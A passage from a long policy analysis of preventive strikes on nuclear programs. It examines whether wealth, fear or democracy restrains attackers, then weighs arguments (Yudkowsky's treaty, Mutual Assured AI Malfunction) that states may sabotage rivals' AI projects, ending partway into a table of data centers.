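Selection can also make strikes look worse than they are. Governments are most likely to attack the rivals they fear most, and those rivals may be unusually determined to get a bomb. If they then rebuild, an observer may blame the attack for a determination that preceded it. More data of the same kind would not remove either bias, because attackers would still choose targets based on what they expected to happen.

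Secrecy also leaves gaps in the data, because a strike that a government only considered is counted only if someone reveals it. The first documents on Kennedy's interest in attacking China came out in 1988, 25 years after the event, so a study written in 1985 would probably have missed much of that case. American deliberations are probably still overrepresented compared with those of governments that have never opened their files. Historians also look hardest at pairs of countries known to be hostile, which would exaggerate the link between past conflict and planned strikes.

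### Newer counts

Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical data end in 2000, before the raid on Syria, Stuxnet and the attacks on Iran. In *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, Horschig extends the record to 2023 and includes covert operations. He counts 70 attacks, of which assassinations were the most common, followed by air strikes, sabotage, cyberattacks and drone strikes. Horschig leaves out strikes that states considered but did not carry out, and adds operations against countries that already have nuclear weapons.

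Horschig finds a slight upward trend in attacks, with fifteen in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. Some of the increase may be an artefact, because journalists and satellite companies now notice explosions that might once have passed for accidents, and because the count includes a Russian hacking group's 2022 attempt on American nuclear laboratories, the purpose of which is unknown. Without the attacks attributed to Israel, the total would be much lower. The trend therefore depends heavily on Israel's campaign against Iran and is weak evidence that governments in general have become more willing to strike.

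In *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, Jordan and Whitlark collect nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which governments captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to hold back a weapons program. They think losing a few experts may delay a program but is unlikely to end it. In their view, Israel's attack in June 2025 was unusual because Israel killed many scientists at once, did so alongside air strikes, and claimed responsibility immediately.

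That attack also tested the earlier research. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than news coverage implied, largely because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it, but they did not rule out an attack. By June 2025 this condition had changed, since Israel had already destroyed Iranian air defenses around Tehran and near important nuclear sites. The attack is therefore compatible with their theory, but their data could not have been used to predict when Israel and Iran would begin fighting directly.

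Their forecast of what an attack would achieve has been more accurate in some parts than in others. They warned that Iran's program was dispersed and might include sites the attackers did not know about, and both concerns remain. They also expected Iran to rebuild fairly quickly, but a year after the first strikes American intelligence had apparently not seen it do so. In 2012 they found only two peacetime attacks in seventy years. Counting each war with Iran as one attack, two more occurred within nine months, so a yearly rate calculated from the older record would have been a poor guide to the risk.

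## Did prosperity restrain the states that considered striking?

Statistical studies of attacks on nuclear programs did not test whether an attacker's wealth mattered, so the best available evidence comes from comparing individual cases. The United States was many times richer than China when it decided not to bomb Chinese nuclear plants. Israel was also richer than Iraq and Syria, but it bombed both. Prosperity alone therefore cannot explain who attacked. Officials who argued for restraint talked mostly about retaliation, allies and doubts about the threat.

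### Incomes and decisions

The table gives income per head, meaning a country's yearly output divided by its population. The figures up to 1994 come from Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001), except the Soviet one, which is from a later edition. The book is a standard set of historical estimates, adjusted for inflation and living costs. Because his annual series ends in the late 1990s, the more recent figures come from other sources. Those for Israel and Syria are from a statistics website's page, *Middle Eastern and North Africa Compared by Economy*, and the rest are from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work. These sources use different kinds of dollars, so only the ratios can be compared across all the rows.

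| Would-be attacker and target | Year of figures | Attacker's income | Target's income | Ratio | Strike? | Main costs or doubts that officials raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union | 1950 | 9,561 | 2,841 | 3.4 | No | Soviet conquest of Western Europe; loss of allies |
| US and China | 1964 | 12,773 | 648 | 20 | No | Retaliation; incomplete success; doubt about the threat |
| Iran and Iraq | 1980 | 3,988 | 6,377 | 0.6 | Yes | Already at war |
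| Israel and Iraq | 1981 | 11,358 | 5,041 | 2.3 | Yes | Political damage; a failed raid |
| India and Pakistan | 1984 | 1,060 | 1,324 | 0.8 | No | International condemnation |
| US and North Korea | 1994 | 24,449 | 1,848 | 13 | No | War in Korea |
| US and Syria | 1999 | 34,496 | 4,236 | 8.1 | No (2007) | War with Syria; distrust of intelligence after Iraq |
| Israel and Syria | 2005 | 23,010 | 3,388 | 6.8 | Yes (2007) | Syrian retaliation |
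| Israel and Iran | 2009 | 29,393 | 13,436 | 2.2 | Yes (2025, 2026) | Little on record yet |
| US and Iran | 2018 | 55,335 | 17,011 | 3.3 | Yes (2025, 2026) | Little on record yet |

Some of these figures are close to guesses. Maddison gives North Korea the same income for every year from 1973 to 1991. Israel's lead over Syria is about 2.6 to 1 in his figures for 1997, far less than in the table. Chinese incomes are uncertain too, and Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* says that newer research has substantially raised the estimates for the 1950s. But Americans were about 17 times as rich as the Chinese in 1960 in both Maddison's figures and a revised series. *China versus the United States*, a history of the two countries' confrontations before China had the bomb, uses another set of estimates and puts the American lead at no less than 10 to 1 in every year from 1950 to 1964.

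The table offers only weak evidence that large income gaps go with restraint. Governments attacked in four of the five rows with the smallest income ratios, but in only one of the five with the largest. If five strikes fell at random among ten rows, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 21 percent of the time. The rows are also not independent. All four decisions against striking in the high-ratio group were American, so the pattern may come from something else about the United States, such as its distance from its rivals.

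### Whether richer states had more to lose

The cases do not fit well with the idea that states become less willing to strike as they grow richer and have more to lose. Israel's income per head in 1981 (11,358) was almost the same as America's in 1960 (11,328 in the same dollars), the year Americans elected Kennedy. Kennedy's officials studied ways to attack China's nuclear program but never did, while Begin's government bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Americans were about three times as rich in 2018 as in 1960, and in 2025 their government bombed Iran.

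Israel's behavior toward Iran also changed for reasons that had little to do with income. Around 2010, when Israelis were about twice as rich as Iranians, Israeli leaders seriously discussed bombing Iran but held back. They attacked in 2025, after the two countries had begun fighting openly.

Officials who opposed an attack rarely mentioned economic loss. They worried mainly about a wider war, the reaction of other countries, and whether an attack was needed or would work (see the last column of the table).

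Economic losses came up in two of these debates, though they were largely other countries' losses. In 1950 NSC 68 warned that Western Europe would lose much of its capacity to recover. The journalist Don Oberdorfer later reported that in 1994 General Gary Luck, the American commander in South Korea, estimated that a new Korean war would cause about $1 trillion in economic damage and kill as many as a million people. South Korea's income per head had risen more than fivefold since 1970, so prosperity had made a war there much more expensive. But it is impossible to tell how much the expected economic damage mattered compared with the expected deaths.

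The clearest economic argument in the American files was for war. In 1953, Eisenhower worried about the expense of endless deterrence and its effect on his country's wealth, which made him more willing to consider an attack.

Officials may still have cared more about economic loss than their papers suggest. Everyone knew that a general war with the Soviet Union would wreck economies, so nobody had much reason to list that as a separate concern. Military and diplomatic staff wrote most of the surviving papers, and a president could have been thinking about trade or the stock market without telling them. The evidence therefore rules out only a large, openly discussed role for prosperity.

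### Whether wealth made strikes cheap

Wealth might also make strikes more likely by paying for the means to carry them out. Iran's air raid on Osirak in 1980 did only minor damage, and Israel needed advanced fighters to destroy the reactor quickly. In 2025, only the United States had bombs heavy enough to attack Fordow's underground halls.

But a government does not need a rich population to attempt a raid. In 1980 the average Iranian's income was only about 60 percent of the average Iraqi's, and Iran's air force flew aircraft that the shah had bought when the country was richer. India planned attacks on Pakistan's enrichment plant when Indians were slightly poorer than Pakistanis. Many governments can afford a small force of good aircraft, especially those of large countries or those with oil to sell.

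Wealth did not guarantee an easy strike either. The United States spent more than eight times as much per soldier as China throughout the 1950s, according to *China versus the United States*, and its bombers could reach all of China's populated and industrial areas. Its planners still thought a conventional attack on China's nuclear plants would take too many sorties. It had more than 4,600 strategic nuclear warheads by 1964, but using even one would have made a strike far more damaging politically. The ease of a strike depended on whether a state had the right weapon for the particular target, and wealth is only a rough guide to that.

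The target's wealth also matters. Iraq's income per head nearly doubled between 1970 and 1979, which helped it pay for a French reactor. By 1979 its economy was more than twice the size of Israel's, although the average Israeli was richer. War with Iran then shrank Iraq's economy, but it was still about 60 percent larger than Israel's in 1981, when Israel bombed the reactor. Iraq could therefore afford to start again, and after the raid it did so on a much larger scale.

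### Whether fear for survival outweighed both

Fear explains Israel's decision to bomb Iraq's reactor in 1981 better than wealth does. Israel had fewer than four million people, so a few nuclear bombs could have destroyed most of the country, and Begin spoke of preventing another Holocaust. The Jewish Agency, an Israeli body clearly sympathetic to the decision, describes an Iraqi bomb as a perceived threat to Israel's existence. Fuhrmann and Kreps similarly conclude from a larger set of cases that governments will accept serious consequences if they think a particular country having a bomb would seriously threaten their security.

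China's decision to fight in Korea in 1950 is a useful comparison, although it did not concern a weapons program. Americans were then about 22 times as rich as the Chinese. Famine was widespread in China, more than forty million people were unemployed, and Marshal Lin Biao argued that an American division had ten to twenty times the firepower of a Chinese one. Chinese leaders nevertheless reasoned preventively. Marshal Peng Dehuai, who later commanded the Chinese forces, warned that an American army on the Korean border "could find an excuse anytime it wants" to invade. Mao sought Soviet support to reduce the risk, then sent troops. Fear of an American invasion seems to have outweighed concern about China's weakness, although China may also have felt that it had less to lose because it was poor.

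Fear did not always lead to an attack. Kennedy and some Pentagon officials greatly feared a nuclear China, but the United States did not strike China. It did strike Iran, which could not have threatened American survival. Fear is also hard to measure independently of the decision, because leaders have reason to call a threat existential if they attack and to play it down if they hold back.

American wealth may have encouraged restraint toward China by making China look weak. In 1948 George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, wrote that China would be "at worst an inconsequential enemy" in any war in the foreseeable future. U.S. intelligence analysts predicted in a 1960 national estimate that China would have major economic problems for many years. Robert Johnson's argument that a Chinese bomb would change little was easier to accept when the United States was so far ahead of China.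 Such restraint depends on being much richer than the rival, so it would probably fade as the rival caught up.

### The economic cost of the 2026 war

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 shows that rich states will risk disrupting a highly connected world economy. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Iran disrupted shipping there, which spread the economic cost of the war to countries that had no part in it.

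In June 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, warned that a long disruption to Middle East energy supplies would push some countries into recession and raise inflation and unemployment, with Asian oil importers suffering most, according to AsiaOne's *Disruption of Mideast energy supplies into next year would slam global economy* (2026). A month later the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3 percent in 2026, down from 3.5 percent the year before, according to South China Morning Post's *IMF sees world economy growing just 3% this year amid Iran war* (2026). The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so half a percentage point is worth at least $500 billion. That is only a rough guide to the war's cost, because other things also affected growth.

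The economic damage was greatest near the fighting. Arab News' *Iran war poses Middle East’s biggest economic shock in five decades* (2026) reports an analysis that ranked the war as the region's most widespread economic shock in at least fifty years, although its data go back only to 1980. Jihad Azour, the IMF's director for the region, said the shock was very uneven and the countries directly involved were under severe pressure, according to Radio Farda's Persian-language report *صندوق بین‌المللی پول*.

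In late August, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said the world economy was so far resisting the energy shock. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Global economy so far resisting Iran war energy shock, IMF chief says*, reports that heavy spending on AI infrastructure was helping to offset the loss of energy supplies, though Georgieva also warned of growing pressure on government budgets. Prosperity may therefore have made the war easier to bear. This is consistent with the bargaining model, in which growth restrains an attacker only if the losses from war grow too.

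The economic losses that Trump and Netanyahu expected are not publicly known. They must have known that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, because it had threatened to do so for decades, and its parliament voted to close the strait after the American strikes of June 2025. But Iran did not close it that time, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. Both leaders may have expected another short war with little effect on trade.

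Their later behavior is somewhat better evidence that they accepted the costs. The war went on for months, and Trump was still ruling out negotiations in late August despite the disruption to shipping. He may have thought the losses worthwhile, or that giving way to pressure on oil supplies would be worse. The costs were also easier to accept because the United States exports more energy than it imports, so Asian importers bore costs that might otherwise have fallen on American voters.

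### Whether democratic voters hold leaders back

Most rich countries are democracies, so democracy could explain any restraint that seems to come from wealth. In 1992 the political scientist Randall Schweller argued that only undemocratic great powers fight preventive wars against rising challengers, while democracies seek a settlement or build alliances. One common explanation is that voters die in wars, pay taxes to fund them, and can remove leaders who start them. Another is that a surprise attack offends democratic values. Eisenhower thought a first strike on the Soviet Union was impossible partly because Congress would have had to vote for war in secret.

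American restraint toward the Soviet Union fits this argument, but the attacks on nuclear programs do not. Israel and the United States, both democracies, made every peacetime strike in the table. An air raid may harm voters too little for them to object, and Israel lost no pilots in its raid on Osirak.

*Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks 2013) points out another weakness in the argument about costs. If voters opposed war because it was expensive, democracies would be peaceful toward everyone, but they mainly avoid fighting one another. Tomz and Weeks therefore tested whether voters object less to attacking some countries than others. In 2010 they surveyed 762 adults in Britain and 1,273 in the United States about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and had refused all requests to stop.

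Tomz and Weeks told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. They also varied whether it was an ally and whether it traded heavily with the respondent's country, since respondents might otherwise have assumed both of a democracy. Respondents then said whether they would support an attack on the country's nuclear sites.

| Respondents | Support if the target was not a democracy | Support if it was a democracy | Difference |
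|---|---|---|---|
| British | About 34% | About 21% | 13 points |
| American | About 53% | About 42% | 11 points |

Respondents viewed attacks on democracies and non-democracies differently mainly because of how threatening the country seemed and whether an attack seemed moral. They did not expect an attack on a democracy to be much more costly or more likely to fail. This fits the historical cases, in which officials argued more about the threat than about economic loss.

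In the scenario, about half of the Americans supported attacking an undemocratic country with no record of aggression. The British were somewhat poorer but less willing to attack, the opposite of what one would expect if wealth made people cautious. Two countries are far too few to test that idea, though, and Americans may have been more willing because their armed forces are much stronger. People may also be more willing to approve a strike in a survey than in reality, especially since respondents read that an attack could prevent the country from making any nuclear weapons.

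Johns and Davies found a similar result in *Democratic Peace or Clash of Civilizations*, which varied the target's main religion as well as its government. Both the British and American publics were somewhat more willing to use force against dictatorships than against democracies. Experiments in many other countries support this finding, but the results from China conflict. A large survey experiment there found the same reluctance to attack democracies. In a comparison of Brazil and China, however, Chinese respondents made no such distinction once the researchers took account of whether the United Nations had approved the use of force. In both countries, UN approval had a larger effect than whether the target was a democracy.

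Researchers also dispute what these results mean. *Separate but Unequal* (Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy, 2025) argues that when Americans read the word "democracy" they tend to imagine a mostly white country, and that this explains much of their reluctance. Its evidence includes two new experiments and a reanalysis of earlier ones. Other researchers have challenged this conclusion and designed experiments to separate the effects of race and government.

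Whichever side is right, this reluctance would have protected few of the countries in the table, since most of the targets were dictatorships. The experiments did not vary how rich the respondents' country was or how much a strike would reduce their own incomes. To test the effect of prosperity directly, researchers would have to tell some respondents that a strike would cost them a large part of their income, and others that it would cost them almost nothing.

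### The limits of the comparison

Ten decisions by four governments are too few to separate wealth from other causes. The United States was the richest country in the table, but also the strongest and the farthest from most of its rivals. Israel was small and close to its enemies. Israel might have decided differently at the same level of wealth if it had been an ocean away from Iraq, and so might the United States if Chinese bombers could have easily reached it in 1964.

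The table leaves out rich countries that never considered a strike, either because no rival's weapons program threatened them or because the idea seemed absurd to them. If prosperity works mainly by keeping governments from considering preventive war at all, a comparison of only those that did consider it will miss most of prosperity's effect.

None of these cases involved two sides that both expected to become far richer if they stayed at peace. The United States and China did, however, grow far richer after 1964. Between 1960 and 2018, income per person rose about threefold in the United States and twelvefold in China, and the two countries became major trading partners. An attack in 1964 might have put much of this at risk, but American officials could not weigh gains they did not foresee. Their intelligence agencies expected years of economic trouble in China.

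## The argument that states will sabotage a rival's AI program

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea of bombing AI facilities to a wide audience in March 2023. He wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should ban the development of more powerful AI and enforce the ban with air strikes if necessary. Two years later, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage each other's AI programs even without a treaty, because each would fear the other's future strength. Israel bombed reactors out of a similar fear, but unlike the United States and China, the countries it attacked had no nuclear weapons.

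### Yudkowsky's treaty and the Osirak precedent

Yudkowsky believes that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models, with no exceptions for governments or armies. As David Abecassis recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Yudkowsky wanted the countries that agreed to the ban to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country that hadn't agreed broke it. He also wanted the nuclear-armed countries among them to accept some risk of nuclear war.

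Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes. He replied that treaty members would use conventional weapons, and that the target might retaliate with nuclear ones. He wanted members to announce their intentions well in advance, because he thinks unclear threats helped start both world wars. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he described the force behind such a treaty as "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

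Critics objected that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them. Yudkowsky agreed that striking a state that had not signed would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent and said that without it, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. One critic, who thought Israel had been right to bomb Osirak, answered that the raid was no precedent for a treaty, because it was unlawful and no treaty had authorized it. The critic also argued that governments had greatly feared the spread of nuclear weapons but had never agreed to bomb any country that seemed to be building a reactor.

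The critic was right about the law, since the Security Council condemned the Osirak raid. The raid therefore shows only that a state can carry out such a strike and suffer little for it. Yudkowsky's historical claim is also doubtful, because Iraq would probably not have had a plutonium bomb by 1991 even with the reactor.

Yudkowsky's reason for attacking also differs from Begin's. Begin feared what Iraq would do with a bomb, whereas Yudkowsky fears an AI that nobody could control, whoever built it. A government that shared his view would want to stop its allies' programs and its own as well as its enemies'. Governments that shared it would have no shift in power to fight over among themselves, and a treaty to stop such programs would need force only against governments that disagreed. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*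 (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), follows this reasoning. It allows narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort, partly to deter governments that wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed Scale AI when the three published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. The paper introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a situation in which no state dares to seek AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other even after being hit first.

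Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If it keeps control of the AI, it may be able to dominate China, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten China. Either way, China has a reason to stop the project. If American leaders expect this, they may prefer to slow down or negotiate. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, or with Russia in China's place.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state to escalate in steps. It would start with espionage, then covertly disrupt the rival's training runs, then turn to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers. The next step would be wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Gradual escalation gives the rival a chance to back down before the two sides are at war.

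*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as a situation that states are already approaching, and does not call for attacks. But it also recommends preserving that situation, for example by telling rivals which projects would provoke sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the paper blurs forecast and recommendation. In a comment below their article, a defender of the paper admitted that the paper could have been clearer. The distinction matters because a government could believe the forecast and still want to avoid the outcome.

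The forecast assumes that a rival will expect to be disempowered, will learn of the project in time, and will be able to disable it without unacceptable consequences. Critics have challenged all three assumptions.

### Whether a rival would expect to be disempowered

A rival has the most to fear if a small lead can suddenly become a large one. The main worry in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the critics, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. American and Chinese models were only months apart when the critics wrote, but if research sped up enormously, a lead of a few months could mean a large difference in capability. The leader might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so.

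Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a gap will open, because progress may stay gradual and China could keep up by stealing the leading model's weights. In the comments, the paper's defender said such theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it also narrows the gap. Nuclear forces may also survive superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that even an ingenious attempt to disable a rival's missiles might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. The leader then couldn't dominate its rival without risking its own cities.

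Leaders who believed otherwise might still attack, and some Americans have given them reasons for that belief. In 2024 an advisory commission recommended that Congress fund an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

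Three months before *Superintelligence Strategy*, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) used this kind of reasoning to argue against a US race to superintelligence. If superintelligence would be as decisive as supporters of a race think, nuclear-armed rivals have good reason to attack the project. The United States could race without much danger of war only if its rivals failed to understand what was at stake, could not detect the project, or thought they could win. Rivals are unlikely to overlook something that American leaders say in public, and a project of this size would be hard to hide. Rivals that expected to win might hold back, but then the United States could lose the race.

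Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage for the sake of argument, so their case is much weaker for anyone who doubts it. Mazarr doubts it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects AI to advance in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. He also notes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not think they are about to fall decisively behind. But he accepts that leaders' beliefs will matter at least as much as the truth.

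A leading state could try to reassure its rivals, but this runs into the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia. Delaney considers a stronger measure, in which the United States would design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without this safeguard. Like handing over fissile material, this would be more than a promise. However, China would need some way to check the design, and the United States may not want to limit itself in this way.

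### Whether it would know in time

The first three of Abecassis's seven conditions for successful deterrence concern the red line, the point at which a rival would attack. The state building the AI must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, the rival must be able to detect the crossing, and the builder must know where the line is. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as one such line.

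There may be no obvious moment when AI companies cross that line. According to Rendall and colleagues, AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building new AI. If the human share of the work shrinks a little every month, an observer cannot easily say when it is small enough to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem. Companies often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would have to rely on spies to judge this.

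Abecassis also notes that some people think automated research could produce superintelligence too quickly for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say the process would take months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how bad the attack would have to be, but no enemy has used one to shut down the American power grid.

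This reply is fair, but the comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, so a vague threat can still deter. A company, however, could automate its research without any outsider noticing, and a government that fears missing this has reason to attack early. Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts the same incentive for any program a rival can hide. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia.

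Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them. The record on Iran is mixed. The country accepted close inspections in 2015 after years of sabotage and sanctions, but restricted them after later attacks.

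Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centers. Outsiders could detect these activities more easily, but governments would have to give up or delay many useful kinds of AI. A state enforcing such a line would also have to act before anyone knew whether a particular project was dangerous, much as Begin did with Osirak.

### Whether the threat would deter

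Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its AI program under threat loses much the same thing as one whose program is sabotaged. A threatened state may therefore decide it has little to lose by continuing its program.

A threat that only endangers the project must be almost certain to work, but a threat of wider damage can deter even when the sabotage is unreliable. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to the builder, and continuing the project costs 1 more. If sabotage would only end the project, the builder should continue as long as it has more than a 1 percent chance of success. If failure also brought a further loss of 50 as punishment, the builder would need a chance of about 34 percent.

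Abecassis doubts that sabotage would be reliable enough. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy, and even Stuxnet disabled only a small share of Iran's centrifuges. In war games he has seen, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but the sabotage only slowed the projects and never stopped them, though he admits the sample is small. He concludes that MAIM would have to rely on threats against targets other than AI projects, and that such threats are more likely to lead to war.

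Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think training depends on a few very large data centers and fragile supply chains, so an attacker would not need to hit everything.

They also argue that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival. Protecting a project against sabotage would take money and time, and a state that pressed on through repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. This is plausible, but it makes MAIM more like Israel's campaign against Iran than like MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can set up a more stable verification system. If states could not agree on one, the attacker would face the same decision again, perhaps against a better-protected project.

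### The risk of nuclear retaliation

A state that attacked an American or Chinese data center would risk a nuclear reply. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 U.S. Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The vague nuclear threat that Hendrycks and Khoja credit with protecting the power grid might therefore protect AI projects too. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than a nuclear reply.

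Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might accept the danger if it believed it could keep the war limited. Both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange, and a conventional attack or cyberattack might seem unlikely to cause one. The attacker would then weigh the uncertain risk of nuclear war against the uncertain risk of letting the rival's AI program continue.

Suppose a government considers domination and nuclear war equally disastrous. It estimates that the rival's project will lead to domination with probability *q*. An attack would cause a nuclear war with probability *r*. If it did not, it would still have a chance *s* of stopping the project for good. Doing nothing carries a risk of *q*, and attacking carries a risk of *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)*q*. The attack is the smaller risk when

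*q* > *r* / (*r* + *s* − *rs*)

| Chance that the attack causes nuclear war | Chance that it stops the project for good | Government attacks if it puts the chance of domination above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 20% | 36% |
| 30% | 50% | 46% |
| 30% | 20% | 68% |

The percentages are only illustrations, but they show why the form of the attack matters. A government could justify covert sabotage with little evidence if it thought the risk of war was tiny. Before bombing a data center, it would need to be much surer that the project would let the rival dominate it, and surer still if it thought nuclear war would be worse than domination. An attack that could only delay the project would be harder to justify, because *s* would be low.

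The target would also have to decide whether to continue its AI program after an attack. Delaney expects many Americans would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance, which would favor a settlement, especially if China offered to limit its own program too. But American leaders might think China was bluffing or fear looking weak.

Norms could also restrain an attacker. Training an AI model is now a normal commercial activity, and Wildeford and Delaney note that firing missiles at a data center would seem completely unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and the threat to sabotage it as self-defense. That claim of self-defense would be hard to defend under the *Caroline* test, because a training run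 is not an armed attack and its military effects might be months or years away.

### Whether threats would slow the race

Fear of sabotage could speed up AI development, though MAIM's supporters hope it will slow development down. Rehman and colleagues suggest that the first state to reach superintelligence could then block any attack. If so, a threatened state would have a reason to hide its project and finish quickly.

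*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. In its model, striking first becomes worthwhile when the value of victory exceeds

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage from retaliation if this fails, and *I* is the cost of acting. With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the threshold is about 12 when the chance of success is 90 percent, and 910 when it is 10 percent. Secure nuclear weapons therefore make it safe to wait. In the model's AI race, the loser is completely dominated and cannot hit back, so waiting is dangerous. But this describes the situation after someone has won. Until then, both sides still have their nuclear weapons.

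Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about cooperation. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather that nobody raced and races only because it expects others to. Reliable verification could then be enough to stop the race, unless one side wanted dominance for its own sake.

Critics and supporters of MAIM also disagree about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead recommends that AI systems be dispersed and well defended, and that each side formally promise not to attack the other's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes resilience in place of threats and all-out racing. Mueller, who led RAND's study of striking first, also helped write the "hair-trigger" warning.

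Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. He hopes that resilience will do the same for AI. But unlike a protected missile, which mainly lets its owner retaliate, a protected data center lets its owner keep building what the rival fears. Resilience would make an attack less likely to succeed, but the rival would still have as much reason to fear the project. It would work best if Mazarr is right that AI will not advance in a sudden leap.

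Barnett and Scher (2025) identify a difficulty with leaving projects exposed to sabotage in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*: security would have to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage the work. They think mutual threats could slow AI and limit its misuse, but they rate the risk of war as high.

### Which nuclear cases it resembles

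Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, which they call preemption. By the usual definition that action was prevention, as most attacks on AI projects would be. The comparison is apt in some ways, since Israel and the United States used covert sabotage before bombing and have had to strike repeatedly, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The nearest precedents involving a nuclear-armed target are attacks that officials discussed or threatened but did not carry out: American attacks on the Soviet Union in the early 1950s and on its missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet attack on China in 1969. These cases suggest that a target's nuclear weapons may well deter leaders from ordering an attack, even though officials still discuss one.

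Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation from spying and covert sabotage to open attacks on data centers. The lower steps have better historical precedents than open attacks do. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges without starting a war, and states regularly spy on nuclear-armed rivals and hack into their computers.

The United States and China already have nuclear weapons and could retaliate with them, which should make an open attack less likely than in the nuclear cases. But if leaders believed that a rival's AI would soon make their own nuclear weapons useless, they would have a motive to attack that Kennedy did not have in 1963, when China could not threaten the American arsenal.

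## How an AI program differs from a nuclear program as a target

A frontier AI program would be a harder target than the reactors in Iraq and Syria, even for an attacker that did not fear nuclear retaliation. Its data centers are easy to find, but there are many of them, and its trained models are files, so copies could survive a strike. Its progress is also hard to measure from outside, so a government would struggle to know when to strike and whether a strike had worked. It most resembles a nuclear program in its need for chips, whose supply depends on very few companies.

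### Many large sites instead of one

Israel had to destroy one building in Iraq and one in Syria. For Iran, Fuhrmann listed six facilities. The American AI industry is more dispersed than any of these programs, although its biggest sites are enormous. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, ranks these sites in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by how much electricity their computing hardware can draw. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

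| Site | Power in November 2026 (megawatts) | Planned power (megawatts) | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 1,925 by 2028 | Amazon | Anthropic |
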